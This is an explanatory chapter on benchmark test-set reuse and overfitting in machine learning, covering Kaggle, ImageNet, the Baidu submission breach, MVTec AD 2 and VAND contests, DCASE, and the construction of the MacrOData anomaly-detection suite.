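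In most competitions, the public and private scores, averaged over all submissions, differed by less than two points. In five competitions scored by accuracy, the public score was higher by a larger margin. One was the robotics competition, and the other four had very little test data: one had a public part of 90 examples, two had private parts of 100 and 209, and the last had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to guard against adaptive overfitting.

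This is good evidence about accuracy on large test sets, but weaker evidence about anomaly detection. For the 40 AUROC competitions, Kaggle's public records contain only total scores, not per-example results, so Roelofs and colleagues couldn't calculate error bars. The overall results looked similar to those for accuracy, but they couldn't separate overfitting from noise among the best submissions. Anomalies are also rare, so a table with 10,000 rows may contain only 50 of them.

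Kaggle's participants also have a reason not to overfit, because they know that the private part of the test set decides the prize. A team that chases small gains on the public leaderboard is likely to hurt its final result. On a benchmark whose visible ranking is final, the same gains bring recognition. Kaggle also limits how often teams may submit. Roelofs and colleagues question whether limits on reuse make machine learning more reliable, but their data come from Kaggle, so the data can't show what would happen without such limits.

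### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

Benchmarks outside competitions usually have no second test set, so Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new test sets for two of them. The ImageNet set has 10,000 images, and the set for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, has 2,000. They selected new photographs from the original sources and period, and repeated the original labelling procedures as closely as they could.

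"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" rebuilt ImageNet's validation set, whose labels are public, rather than the hidden test set on the challenge's server. Most papers had developed and tested models on the validation set, so it was used more and protected less than the test set. If adaptive overfitting is a serious problem anywhere, it should show up on the validation set.

Accuracy did fall sharply, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The table shows some of the models.

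| Dataset | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | PNASNet (best on the original) | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% |

Recht and colleagues divide each drop into three parts:

- The adaptivity gap is the difference between a model's score on the old test set and its score on unlimited data of the same kind. This is where adaptive overfitting would appear.
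- The distribution gap comes from differences between the old and new kinds of data, such as harder photographs.
- The last part is sampling error, which is at most about one point for 10,000 images.

The new scores of a single model can't separate the first two, but comparing older and newer models helps. The ranking hardly changed on the new images, and the gains of the past decade grew. Adaptive overfitting should have shrunk or erased those gains, because newer models come after years of tuning on the old images. On ImageNet, the new accuracy is about 1.11 times the old one, minus 20.2 points, so an improvement from 70% to 80% on the old images corresponds to one from 57.5% to 68.6% on the new ones. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69.

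Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images are probably slightly harder than the originals. They asked online workers to select the photographs that showed a given object, then used the results to build three test sets in different ways. In the first set, an average of 73% of workers had selected each image, close to the original test set's 71%, and accuracy fell by an average of 11.8 points. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points on the set with an average selection rate of 85%, and rose by 2.1 points on the set with a rate of 93%. All three sets had correct labels and came from the same pool of images. A seemingly minor choice in building a test set can thus change scores by 14 points, about the gap between the worst and best networks developed after AlexNet.

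They also offer a simple model of why harder images preserve the ranking. In this model, each classifier has a skill, each image has a difficulty, and the difficulties follow a normal distribution. If the average difficulty rises, every classifier's accuracy falls by the same amount on the probit scale, which converts percentages into standard deviations. Near the top of the range, that amount corresponds to fewer percentage points, so good classifiers lose fewer points than weak ones.

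This model slightly weakens the argument from the slope, since a harder test set would produce a slope above 1 by itself. On the probit scale, AlexNet fell by 0.31 and PNASNet by 0.36. If PNASNet had fallen only as far as AlexNet, it would have scored about 73.7% instead of 72.2%. The 1.5-point difference could equally come from adaptive overfitting, sampling error, or a wider spread of difficulties in the new images.

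Recht and colleagues acknowledge another gap in their evidence. If adapting to the old test set made every model lose about the same number of points on the new one, the ranking and the slope would look normal. Ruling this out would require new images drawn from exactly the same distribution as the old ones. Kaggle's random splits do share a distribution, and the typical difference in scores between them was small.

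### Why there was so little overfitting

Researchers have proposed several explanations for these results. The first, which Blum and Hardt themselves suggested, is that people behave somewhat like the Ladder. If researchers build only on methods that clearly beat the previous best, most test results don't influence what they do next, and little information leaks from the test set.

Recht and colleagues add that the number of possible models may be smaller than it seems, because researchers train similar networks on the same data with similar methods and can't produce an arbitrary list of answers as the guessing attack does. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) estimates this number from the length of the shortest description that would convey a model to an expert who had been asleep since the test set came out. If 400 bits are enough, there are at most 2^400 such models, and accuracy on ImageNet's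 50,000 validation images overstates true accuracy by at most about 5 percentage points. This bound holds however many models researchers tried, because the count includes every model with a description that short.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) develops another explanation, that models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models are each 80% accurate on 10,000 images. If their errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.57 points. If one is right and the other wrong on only 4% of images, the standard deviation is 0.2 points. A team that picks the highest-scoring of several similar models therefore gains less from chance. Recht and colleagues found many shared errors on CIFAR-10, and Blum and Hardt found that the top 50 submissions in the photo competition were highly correlated.

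Finally, *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that the worst-case error is smaller with more classes, because a random guess is then rarely right and its score reveals less. For 1,000 submissions and 50,000 examples, the upper bound on this error is about 0.14 with two classes and 0.02 with ImageNet's 1,000, leaving out constants and logarithms.

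Recht and colleagues say that their experiments offer little evidence for preferring one explanation to another. The difference matters for anomaly detection, where the factors that depend on the data protect a hidden test set less than they protected ImageNet. Anomaly labels have only two values, so they lack the protection that many classes provide. Detectors also disagree far more than image networks do, as their scores on *ADBench*'s Http dataset showed. Other explanations may still apply, since researchers may ignore small improvements and their methods may have short descriptions.

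### The Baidu case

The best-known breach of a submission limit was on ImageNet's evaluation server, which allowed two submissions a week. In June 2015 ImageNet (2015) announced that a team from the Chinese internet company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. The limit would have allowed about 48. The team once made more than 40 submissions in five days.

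On 11 May, Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58%, down from 5.98% in its original entry (AIwire, 2015). This was lower than the 4.8% Google and 4.94% Microsoft had reached that February, and lower than the usual estimate of 5.1% for people.

The organisers said the extra submissions let a team pick the best of many nearly identical systems, which gives a "small but potentially significant advantage", and use the test data to decide what to develop next. The organisers asked Baidu not to submit for 12 months, because any system built on those results would also be affected. Ren Wu, who signed the team's message, apologised for what he called a mistake. Baidu dismissed the scientist it held responsible, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu fires scientist responsible for breaching rules in high-profile supercomputer AI test*.

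We can estimate how much the team could have gained by picking its best result. The newspaper reports a test set of 100,000 images, so an error rate near 4.7% has a standard deviation of about 0.07 percentage points. If the team had submitted 200 equally good systems with independent errors, the best would have beaten the average by about 0.18 points. With the permitted 48 submissions, the gain would have been about 0.15 points, so breaking the limit would have added only about 0.03. Real systems share most of their errors, which makes both gains smaller.

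Luck of this kind cannot account for the improvement of 1.4 points, and it probably doesn't account for the whole lead of 0.22 over Google. Using 200 scores to guide the system's development could have produced a larger gain, though nobody outside Baidu can say how large. The organisers were still right to object, since other teams had kept to the limit and the differences at the top were a few tenths of a point. A submission limit works only to the extent that organisers can tell who is submitting.

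### Rankings and scores

Hardt later generalized from this work in a book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), and in an essay of the same name for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He argues that benchmark scores do not carry over even between similar datasets, but rankings often do, so benchmarks are mainly useful to science for ranking models. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because researchers ignored the statistical advice to lock test sets away and made progress anyway. An October 2026 interview in Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, introduces him as thinking that AI benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

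His best evidence besides the rebuilt test sets is an experiment designed to change how the architectures ranked. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) used noisy web images to build a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different from it. They trained the main ImageNet-era architectures on it from scratch, and the architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

Hardt himself says that the stability of the ImageNet era does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking of language models. Anomaly detection suites also average over many different datasets, and their rankings have been less stable than ImageNet's. UB-GOLD's ranking, for example, changed when the checkpoint rule changed. An average over 57 tables that have little in common is therefore closer to the benchmarks Hardt excludes than to ImageNet.

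Researchers still disagree about how much care hidden test sets need. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, describes the findings on Kaggle and ImageNet as deeply surprising and treats overfitting from reuse as a lesser problem than people had feared. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports more mixed results for automated hyperparameter searches, which follow validation scores more closely than people do. In about 40% of the searches, the final settings did worse on fresh data than settings the search had already found.

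It is also unclear whether a ranking stays valid when everyone tunes on the test set. Many researchers seem to assume that it does because every method gets the same advantage. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) points out that no earlier study had isolated this case, and sets out to test it by giving the tuning procedure direct access to the test set for every model. The audit of UB-GOLD found that the advantage differs between methods in anomaly detection.

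## MVTec AD 2 and DCASE: private labels for images and sound

Some anomaly detection benchmarks also have hidden test sets. MVTec AD 2, a collection of factory photographs, has a fixed private test set on an evaluation server, while the DCASE challenge on machine sounds uses new machines for its test. For both, we can compare scores on open and hidden data.

### MVTec AD and its ceiling

MVTec, a German machine-vision company, released the original MVTec AD in 2019 with public test labels. *Unveiling the Unseen* (2023) counts 5,354 pictures of five textures and ten objects, with 73 types of defect. Detectors train on 3,629 pictures of flawless products, and the other 1,725 are for testing. A mask marks the defective pixels for each faulty product, so researchers can test whether a detector locates the defect as well as whether it rejects the product.

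*Kaputt* (Höfer, Henning and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best AUROCs for telling faulty products from good ones reach 99.9% on MVTec AD and VisA, a similar dataset. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) reports 98.7% on MVTec AD for a detector trained on only eight normal pictures of each product. In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) retrained another leading detector, which averaged 99.7% and reached 100% on eight of the 15 categories.

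Scores on MVTec AD are so close to the maximum that even a large change to a detector barely affects them. INP-Former summarises the normal parts of each test picture in a few "prototypes", rebuilds the picture's features from them, and flags whatever it rebuilds badly. Removing the prototypes lowered its AUROC by 1.4 points on MVTec AD and by 4.9 on MVTec AD 2.

A detector with a near-perfect AUROC can also miss many defects in practice. Liang and Osorio Rivera set a single alarm threshold for all the MVTec AD categories, two standard deviations above the average score of the normal images. At that threshold, INP-Former missed 36% of the 250 images with the smallest defects.

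### The new dataset and its three test parts

Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025), in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, introduced a harder dataset because the leading methods on the old one often scored within a point of each other. It has more than 8,000 pictures of eight products: cans, fabric, fruit jelly, rice, sheet metal, vials, wall plugs and walnuts. Some are transparent or shiny, and others overlap. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RoBiS*, found that over 20% of the defects cover fewer than 281 pixels, and the smallest covers five, in pictures of roughly 2.7 to 5 million pixels.

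All training pictures show flawless products under regular lighting. The test data have three parts:

- The public part covers every lighting condition, and its masks come with the download.
- The private part has the same lighting as the training pictures.
- The private mixed part shows the same scenes as the private part, with lighting drawn at random from four to six conditions per product.

Because the two private test sets show the same scenes, a difference in scores between them is mainly due to the lighting. MVTec releases the private images but not their masks, and scores predictions only through its server.

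Hiding the masks does protect against contamination from published answers. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, hosts a copy of the open part with its masks, reformatted for fine-tuning models that answer questions about pictures. A model trained on this copy would have seen the public masks but not the private ones. However, many of the defects are visible to people, so a determined team could draw its own masks for the private pictures.

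### AU-PRO and SegF1

MVTec AD 2 has two main measures of how well a detector locates defects. AU-PRO is the area under the per-region overlap curve:

1. Flag every pixel that scores above some threshold.
2. For each separate defect, compute the share of its pixels that the detector flagged, and average these shares over all defects.
3. Compute the false-positive rate, which is the share of normal pixels that the detector flagged.
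4. Repeat this at lower and lower thresholds, and plot the average overlap against the false-positive rate.
5. Take the area under the curve up to a fixed false-positive rate, and divide it by that rate so that a perfect detector gets 100%.

A tiny scratch therefore counts as much as a large stain. The usual limit on the false-positive rate is 30%, which allows 1.2 million false alarms in a picture of four million pixels. Heckler-Kram and colleagues consider this too lenient for factories and use 5%. One version of INP-Former scored 57.4% on the public part with the 30% limit and 32.1% with the 5% limit.

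When Heckler-Kram and colleagues released the dataset, the leading methods they tested all scored below 60% average AU-PRO. Within two months, RoBiS, the detector from Li and colleagues, reached 67.3% on the private part with the 5% limit.

SegF1 is the pixel-level F1 score, computed on the pooled pixels of all test images of a product and then averaged over the eight products. Participants have to choose the threshold without the private labels.

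The two measures can differ sharply. Suppose one defect covers 100,000 pixels and another covers 100, and a detector marks the first perfectly but misses the second. Its SegF1 is almost 100%, but its average overlap is only 50%. Now suppose a detector fully marks a 281-pixel defect in a picture of four million pixels, but also flags 0.1% of the normal pixels. Its AU-PRO is at least 98%, even with the stricter limit. But the roughly 4,000 wrongly flagged pixels reduce precision to about 7%, so its SegF1 is only 12%. In practice, RoBiS had an AU-PRO of 62% and a SegF1 of 14% on the private pictures of wall plugs.

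### The 2025 contest

VAND (Visual Anomaly and Novelty Detection) is a yearly workshop with a contest. The contest at the 2025 edition, VAND 3.0, used MVTec AD 2 and ran for seven weeks. To avoid "extensive hyperparameter tuning on the official test data", VAND allowed each account two submissions a week. That limit of about 14 in all is far too low for the guessing attack on Kaggle-style leaderboards to gain much. Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) count 136 leaderboard entries from 42 users, or about three each, in *From Benchmarks to Reality*. The true number of submissions may be higher, because users could delete entries and one team could have several accounts.

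The organisers ranked methods by

final rank = ½ × (rank by SegF1 on private + rank by SegF1 on private mixed)

If one method ranks first on the private part and second on the mixed part, and another does the reverse, both get an average rank of 1.5. The tie goes to the method with the smaller difference between its two scores, which is normally the one that did better under changed lighting.

Participants could train only on normal images, and they had to publish their code and a technical report. The organisers disqualified any result they couldn't reproduce. This rule is also the main protection against hand-drawn masks. Ten teams supplied both code and report, but only five methods made the final table, which gives SegF1 scores as percentages.

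| Method | Private | Private mixed |
|---|---|---|
| ISVL | 53.8 | 51.4 |
| RoBiS | 51.0 | 46.5 |
| ASEG | 50.4 | 44.5 |
| SuperAD | 47.8 | 43.2 |
| Filter-Former | 44.4 | 39.7 |
| Best earlier method on each part | 21.8 | 16.7 |

All five at least doubled the best earlier scores, and four of them built on INP-Former. Part of the gain came from turning anomaly scores into better masks. Li and colleagues passed their rough masks to Segment Anything, a general-purpose model that outlines objects, and their SegF1 on the public part rose from 34.4 to 46.9. Most of that increase came from filling in the insides of fabric defects. RoBiS scored 87.5 on private fabric pictures, against 22.0 for the best earlier method, but only 1.9 on cans. A factory that only wants to reject faulty cloth would gain much less from the filling than SegF1 suggests.

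The rules also left room for tuning by product. RoBiS used Segment Anything in one way for fabric and walnuts, in another for most other products, and not at all for rice. It also used the largest version of the model for the private part and a smaller one for the mixed part. Li and colleagues don't explain why they used different sizes. They may have chosen them by comparing scores from the server, or for another reason. SuperAD (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) set a separate threshold for each product by maximising F1 on the public test labels, according to a later paper that builds on it.

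### The 2026 contest

*SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to VAND 4.0. The new rules required the same architecture and hyperparameters for all eight products. They also rewarded speed more, since nobody in 2025 had reported running time or memory use. VAND offered about $6,000 for the best trade-off between efficiency and performance, twice the prize for the best performance alone.

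SuperADD scored 57.4 on the private part and 54.4 on the mixed part, beating the 2025 winner under stricter rules. It uses a large pretrained network without further training. The network converts small patches of normal pictures into vectors, which the detector stores. The detector then scores each patch of a new picture by the distance from its vector to the nearest stored one, much as KNN does.

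Its threshold comes only from normal pictures. Roming and colleagues set aside an eighth of the training pictures, take the score that 95% of those pictures' pixels fall below, and multiply it by a constant. They found constants between 1.3 and 1.5 worked well. A factory could follow this procedure without having seen a defect, although the constant came from experiments.

### Public and private scores compared

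If researchers had overfitted to the public part, their methods should score lower on the private ones. Comparing the public part with the private mixed part is fairer, because both have varied lighting. The table shows the methods that have scores for all three parts, using the 5% limit for AU-PRO.

| Method | Measure | Public | Private | Private mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperADD | SegF1 | 62.6 | 57.4 | 54.4 |
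| RoBiS | SegF1 | 46.9 | 51.0 | 46.5 |
| INP-Former, one prototype | AU-PRO | 32.1 | 37.1 | 34.0 |
| INP-Former, six prototypes | AU-PRO | 26.7 | 34.5 | 28.5 |

RoBiS lost only 0.4 points between the public and the mixed part, and both versions of INP-Former gained almost two. SuperADD lost 8.3 points, nearly all because of wall plugs, where its SegF1 fell from 79.2 on the public part to 18.4 on the mixed part. Without wall plugs, its averages would be 60.2 and 59.5.

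Roming and colleagues attribute the fall to the wall plug pictures in the private test sets, which are harder and have subtler defects. This is plausible because ISVL and RoBiS also scored below 15 on the private wall plugs. But Roming and colleagues processed pictures in patches partly to avoid false alarms they had seen on wall plugs, so overfitting may explain some of the fall.

Liang and Osorio Rivera tested more directly whether choices made on the public part carry over. They tried seven prototype counts, from one to 16, and a single prototype had the best AU-PRO on the public part. INP-Former's default is six, and on the original MVTec AD one prototype had done worst. They then submitted the versions with one and six prototypes to the server. The single-prototype version scored 2.6 points higher on the private part and 5.5 points higher on the mixed part, the same margin as on the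 public part. They trained each version only once, but in this case the setting chosen using public labels also worked on hidden data.

None of these comparisons can reveal overfitting to the private parts. Unlike Kaggle, VAND used the same private scores for its running leaderboard and its final ranking. Measuring this overfitting would require a third hidden part that the organisers score only once.

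### DCASE and machines that nobody could tune on

DCASE (Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events) is a yearly challenge, and one of its tasks is to detect faults from the sound of a machine. Teams train detectors on recordings of normal operation with factory noise in the background. They develop their methods on a group of machines that comes with labelled faults, and the organisers rank the methods on a different group.

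In 2025 the development data covered seven machine types: toy cars, toy trains, bearings, fans, gearboxes, sliders and valves. The evaluation data covered eight others, including a coffee grinder, a home camera and a screw feeder. Teams got normal recordings of the new machines to train on, but no labelled faults. They could tune a general method on the first seven machine types, but couldn't choose a checkpoint or hyperparameter by how well it detected faults in the new ones.

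The DCASE results page lists AUROC and partial AUROC for all 15 machine types. Partial AUROC covers only the range with few false alarms. The official score is the harmonic mean of both measures over the eight new machines, with AUROC counted twice. We can apply the same formula to the seven old machines. The table shows the top three teams, the organisers' baseline and three other teams, with ranks among all submitted systems.

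| Team | Rank | Development score | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang_MYPS | 1 | 60.2 | 61.6 |
| Saengthong_SCITOK | 2 | 65.2 | 61.6 |
| Yang_NBU | 3 | 60.0 | 61.2 |
| Jiang_THUEE | 10 | 69.4 | 59.8 |
| Baseline | 58 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Kim_DAU | 111 | 74.0 | 49.0 |
| Emon_HDK | 121 | 77.0 | 45.2 |

The two teams with the highest development scores finished near the bottom, scoring below the roughly 50 that guessing would get. The new machines were probably not much harder overall, because the baseline scored the same on both groups. The winner and the third-placed team did slightly better on the new machines.

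Overfitting to the seven development machines is the obvious explanation for the large drops, but there may be others. A programming error could also explain Emon_HDK's AUROC of just 30 on one new machine. The teams also seem to have reported their own development scores, since one is listed as a partial AUROC of 2,550 on a scale that ends at 100. Still, a high development score was clearly a poor guide to the ranking.

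Many teams ignored thresholds, which the official score does not use. Nine of the 35 teams and the baseline labelled every test recording as faulty. This gave them an F1 of 66.7%, because half of the recordings were faulty. In the VAND contests, a team that flagged every pixel would have come last or close to it.

### A standing server or a new test each year

MVTec AD 2's fixed test set makes results comparable over time. For example, SuperADD beat the 2025 winner by 3.6 points on the same private images. Comparing DCASE scores from different years means little if the machines differ. In 2025 the winning DCASE system's AUROC was 90 on the screw feeder and 44 on a remote-controlled toy car, so the choice of machines can matter far more than the differences between the top teams. Running the same baseline every year makes a rough comparison possible.

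A fixed test set, however, gradually loses its independence. Roming and colleagues built on SuperAD knowing that it had scored well on the private test sets the year before. This is normal research, but it means that earlier private scores helped shape the new method. New recordings avoid this problem because they haven't influenced any method's design. They also can't be in the training data of a model released before they were.

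Using new machines also tests whether a method works on machines it wasn't developed on, which private labels alone do not. If DCASE had used hidden recordings of the same seven machines, a method that works only on those machines might have scored very well. MVTec AD 2 has this limitation because its private images show the same eight products as the public ones. A good private score is therefore stronger evidence that a detector will find new defects in walnuts than that it will work on a product outside the benchmark.

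Both approaches take a lot of work. Somebody has to record each new DCASE machine both working normally and with faults. The VAND organisers have to review code, rerun submissions and keep the server working. MVTec took the server offline in March 2026 to prepare for the contest, and again in May, until the 22nd, while the organisers determined the winners. Researchers who needed a private score at those times had to wait. Because submissions are also limited, Liang and Osorio Rivera submitted only two of their seven versions, so we don't know how the other five would do on the private test sets.

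For now, the fixed server seems adequate for comparing methods on these eight products, because each team makes few submissions and most of the gaps are small. VAND has already begun to add new data. Its 2026 contest has a second track on Kaputt 2, an extended dataset of defects in retail logistics that was released the day the contest opened. MVTec could similarly add one or two products to its server each year and keep the original eight for comparison.

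## MacrOData: building a suite of 2,446 datasets

MVTec AD 2 covers eight products, and DCASE covered 15 machine types in 2025. Ding and colleagues aimed for breadth instead when they built *MacrOData*, which has 43 times as many datasets as *ADBench*. It has three parts:

- OddBench has 790 real tables with semantic anomalies, such as frauds, equipment failures and network attacks.
- OvRBench has 856 real tables made by one-vs-rest conversion.
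- SynBench has 800 artificial tables.

The real tables come mostly from TabLib, a collection of 627 million tables from the code-sharing site GitHub and from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. TabLib's tables were originally spreadsheets, databases, web pages and PDF files, and very few are related to anomalies.

### How OddBench was filtered

Ding and colleagues reduced TabLib to OddBench in five steps:

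1. They drop every column in which more than a quarter of the values are missing or infinite, and then every row that still contains such a value. They also drop columns that only rise or only fall, since these may be row numbers. A table needs at least 1,000 rows, three numerical columns and a column of categories that could supply labels. About 11 million tables pass. Half of them go to OddBench and half to OvRBench.
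2. They search the category columns for words such as "fraud", "failure", "attack" and "defect". If exactly one value in a table matches, the rows with that value become the anomalies. They then drop the other category columns, so detectors see only numbers.
3. They remove duplicates with a hash, a short code computed from each column. It consists of the averages of five functions of the column's values x: sin(x), cos(e·x), x/(1+|x|), arctan(x) and log(|x|+1). If two tables have a column with the same five averages, they drop one table at random. Reordering the rows or removing other columns doesn't hide a copy.
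4. They train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the labels. A table stays only if the forest separates anomalies from inliers with an AUROC of at least 0.60.
5. They inspect the remaining 2,907 tables by hand. Of these, 1,300 really concerned anomaly detection, and 790 were left after they removed the duplicates that the hash had missed. They also chose which of each table's other categories count as normal.

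A small language model, Qwen3-8B, then gave each table a name, keywords and a broad domain, using the table's metadata.

### What the filter admits and excludes

The keyword search finds a table only if its labels contain one of the listed English words. It will probably miss a table that records fraud as 1 and legitimate payments as 0, or one that uses "estafa", a Spanish word for fraud. The list has no words for diseases, apart from general ones such as "abnormal", so a column with the values "tumour" and "healthy" would not match.

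However, the list includes "rare", "extreme", "critical" and "variance", which have many uses outside anomaly detection. It also seems to match parts of words, since one entry is "vulnerabl". If so, "default" would match because it contains "fault". Manual review was therefore essential, and it rejected 55% of the candidates.

Some odd tables got through anyway. *When Identical Rows Disagree* (Deng, 2026) mentions public OddBench datasets called GlobalSharkAttacks and PokemonMoveType. The first was presumably selected because of the word "attack", but it is not obvious what would count as an anomaly in a table of shark attacks. We can't tell from two odd names out of 690 public datasets how common the problem is, but they do show that "semantic anomaly" covers a wider range of things in OddBench than fraud and machine faults.

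The first step also removes some real anomalies. A broken sensor often produces missing values, and OddBench drops any row that has one.

The random forest test has a good purpose, because if a classifier with all the labels can't tell the anomalies from the inliers, the columns probably contain too little information for any detector. But the test favours anomalies that resemble one another, because a classifier uses some of them to recognise the rest. A table in which every anomaly is different might fail, even though a detector that looks for anything unusual could find them. The test also has no upper limit. Ding and colleagues criticise *ADBench* for including datasets on which nearly every method does well, but none of these five steps removes such datasets from OddBench. A table might even pass because of a column filled in after the event, such as the amount a bank refunded to a fraud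 victim.

### OvRBench's class rules

For OvRBench, Ding and colleagues take the other half of the 11 million tables and keep those with a single column named "label" or "target". That column must have between two and ten different values, and the most common value must cover at least half of the rows. The rows with that value become the inliers. Ding and colleagues then pick an anomaly rate between 5% and 20% at random and keep only enough of the other rows to reach it. For example, if a table has 6,000 rows in its largest class and 4,000 in the others, and the rate is 10%, about 667 of the 4,000 remain as anomalies.

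MacrOData also draws on seven existing collections of classification datasets, which together list 716 datasets, with some overlap. OvRBench takes 201 of its datasets from these collections and the other 655 from TabLib. All of them had to pass a duplicate check and a separability check like OddBench's.

Choosing the largest class as normal is more sensible than choosing any class, because normal data are the majority in most applications. Ding and colleagues call the resulting anomalies "statistical outliers", but the rules ensure only that the anomalies belong to a smaller class and that a classifier can recognise them, not that they lie far from the inliers or in sparse regions. The division between the two suites is also imprecise. A table in this half with a "label" column that marks frauds with a 1 can end up in OvRBench, although its anomalies are as semantic as any in OddBench.

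### SynBench's three generators

SynBench has 160 tables for each of five types of outlier, with 2 to 100 columns and 1,000 to 6,000 rows. Three kinds of generator produce them:

- A Gaussian mixture produces inliers in up to five clusters. To make an outlier, the generator picks a cluster and multiplies its variance by 5 to 10 in some of the columns. In a table with 40 columns, an outlier might look normal in 35 of them and be scattered two to three times as widely as usual in the other five.
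- A structural causal model computes each column from others through a random network of causes. Suppose a motor's temperature controls the speed of its fan. If the generator cuts that link for one row, the fan may run slowly while the motor is hot. The same kind of model also produces outliers by giving one column a large random shock, which passes on to the columns it influences.
- A copula describes how columns depend on each other, separately from the distribution of each column. In a table of heights and weights, the generator might take a person at the 90th percentile of both and move the weight to the 10th. Both values are ordinary, but the combination is not. Other copula outliers have a few columns moved to between the 10th and 30th percentiles, or between the 70th and 90th.

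Because the builders know how they made each outlier, SynBench can show which detectors find which type, but not how often those types occur in real data.

### One split, with only inliers for training

Each real table comes with one fixed split. The training set contains a random half of the inliers, and the test set contains the other half and all the anomalies.

Using a single split adds little error when we average over the whole suite. Suppose a different split would typically change a detector's AUROC on one dataset by 0.03. Averaged over 790 datasets, these changes largely cancel out and leave an error of about 0.03/√790, or 0.001. Ding and colleagues make this argument without the numbers. But the uncertainty for a single dataset is still 0.03, and we cannot measure it from one split. Anyone who uses OddBench to find the best detector for, say, engine faults has only a few datasets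 to average over and should make additional splits.

The split also makes anomalies more common in the test set than in the original table. If 500 of 10,000 rows are anomalies, the test set has those 500 and 4,750 inliers, so the share of anomalies rises from 5% to 9.5%. Random guessing then has an AUPRC of about 0.095 instead of 0.05.

Training only on inliers assumes that the training data contains no anomalies. A factory may be able to collect such data by recording a new machine that it knows works properly, but a bank would first have to find every fraud among its past payments. Researchers can combine the training and test sets to study detection without clean training data, but Ding and colleagues trained all 14 of their methods on inliers only. The random split also assumes that future inliers will resemble past ones, but a bank's customers change their habits.

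#### Identical rows

A random split can also put copies of the same row in both the training and test sets. Deng checked all 690 public OddBench datasets for rows with exactly the same numbers and found this overlap in 355 of them (51%). In 147 datasets, some identical rows have different labels. In 137, at least one test anomaly is identical to a training inlier.

No detector can separate two rows with the same numbers, so such conflicts put a ceiling on AUROC. Suppose 20% of a table's anomalies are identical to half of its inliers. The best possible detector ranks the other 80% above every inlier. The remaining 20% tie with half of the inliers and rank above the other half, so each contributes 0.75. The ceiling is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.95. Deng found a ceiling below 0.95 in 17 datasets and below 0.90 in seven, so the limit is serious in only a few datasets.

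Repetition has a larger effect through the extra weight it gives common rows. If 500 of 1,000 inliers are copies of one row, a detector's AUROC depends heavily on where it ranks that row. Deng recomputed the AUROC of four classical detectors, counting each distinct row once per label. AUROC changed by at least 0.05 on 50 to 61 datasets, depending on the detector, and a different detector ranked first on 30 datasets.

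Deng doesn't treat every repeated row as an error. Five hundred identical payments may be 500 real payments or one payment that a faulty database query copied, and the table alone isn't enough to tell which. *MacrOData*'s own filter probably causes some of the repetition, because two payments that differed only in country or type of shop become identical once it removes those columns.

### What more datasets buy

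The strongest argument for a suite this large is statistical. Suppose one detector has an AUROC 0.01 higher than another on average, and the difference varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.08. The standard error of the average difference is 0.08 divided by the square root of the number of datasets:

- With the 57 datasets of *ADBench*, it is 0.08/√57, or about 0.011. The difference of 0.01 is smaller than its own standard error, so it could easily be due to the choice of datasets.
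- With OddBench's 790 datasets, it is 0.08/√790, or about 0.003. The same difference is now 3.5 standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence.

About 256 datasets would be enough to make it two standard errors.

This calculation treats the datasets as independent, but many are probably related. GitHub has many tables that students and companies have copied, trimmed and adapted from one another. The hash missed 510 duplicates among the 1,300 relevant tables, and the person checking may have missed other related tables, such as two months of readings from the same machine. Suppose the 790 datasets consist of 158 groups of five, and the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average is then 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large, so the suite is equivalent to about 263 independent datasets. The standard error rises to 0.005, and the difference of 0.01 is barely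 two standard errors from zero. The suite would still be much better than *ADBench*, which also has related datasets.

More datasets don't remove bias. If the keyword search and the random forest test happen to favour tables on which one detector does well, ten times as many tables chosen the same way would give a more precise estimate of the same wrong number. The calculation measures how well a result holds for tables like those in OddBench, and a hospital's or a bank's own data may be different.

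### The 50-dataset subsets

Running a slow detector on hundreds of tables is expensive, so Ding and colleagues also offer a subset of 50 datasets for each of the three parts. For OddBench they looked for the 50 datasets S that minimise

Σₘ Σ_M (κₘ(M | OddBench) − κₘ(M | S))²

Here M runs over the 14 methods in their study, and κ₁, κ₂ and κ₃ are the mean, standard deviation and skewness (lopsidedness) of a method's AUROC across datasets. A good subset gives each method nearly the same distribution of scores as the full suite. There are about 5 × 10⁷⁶ ways to choose 50 datasets out of 690, so they used an evolutionary search to try a million subsets. About half were random, and the others were made by swapping one dataset in an earlier subset.

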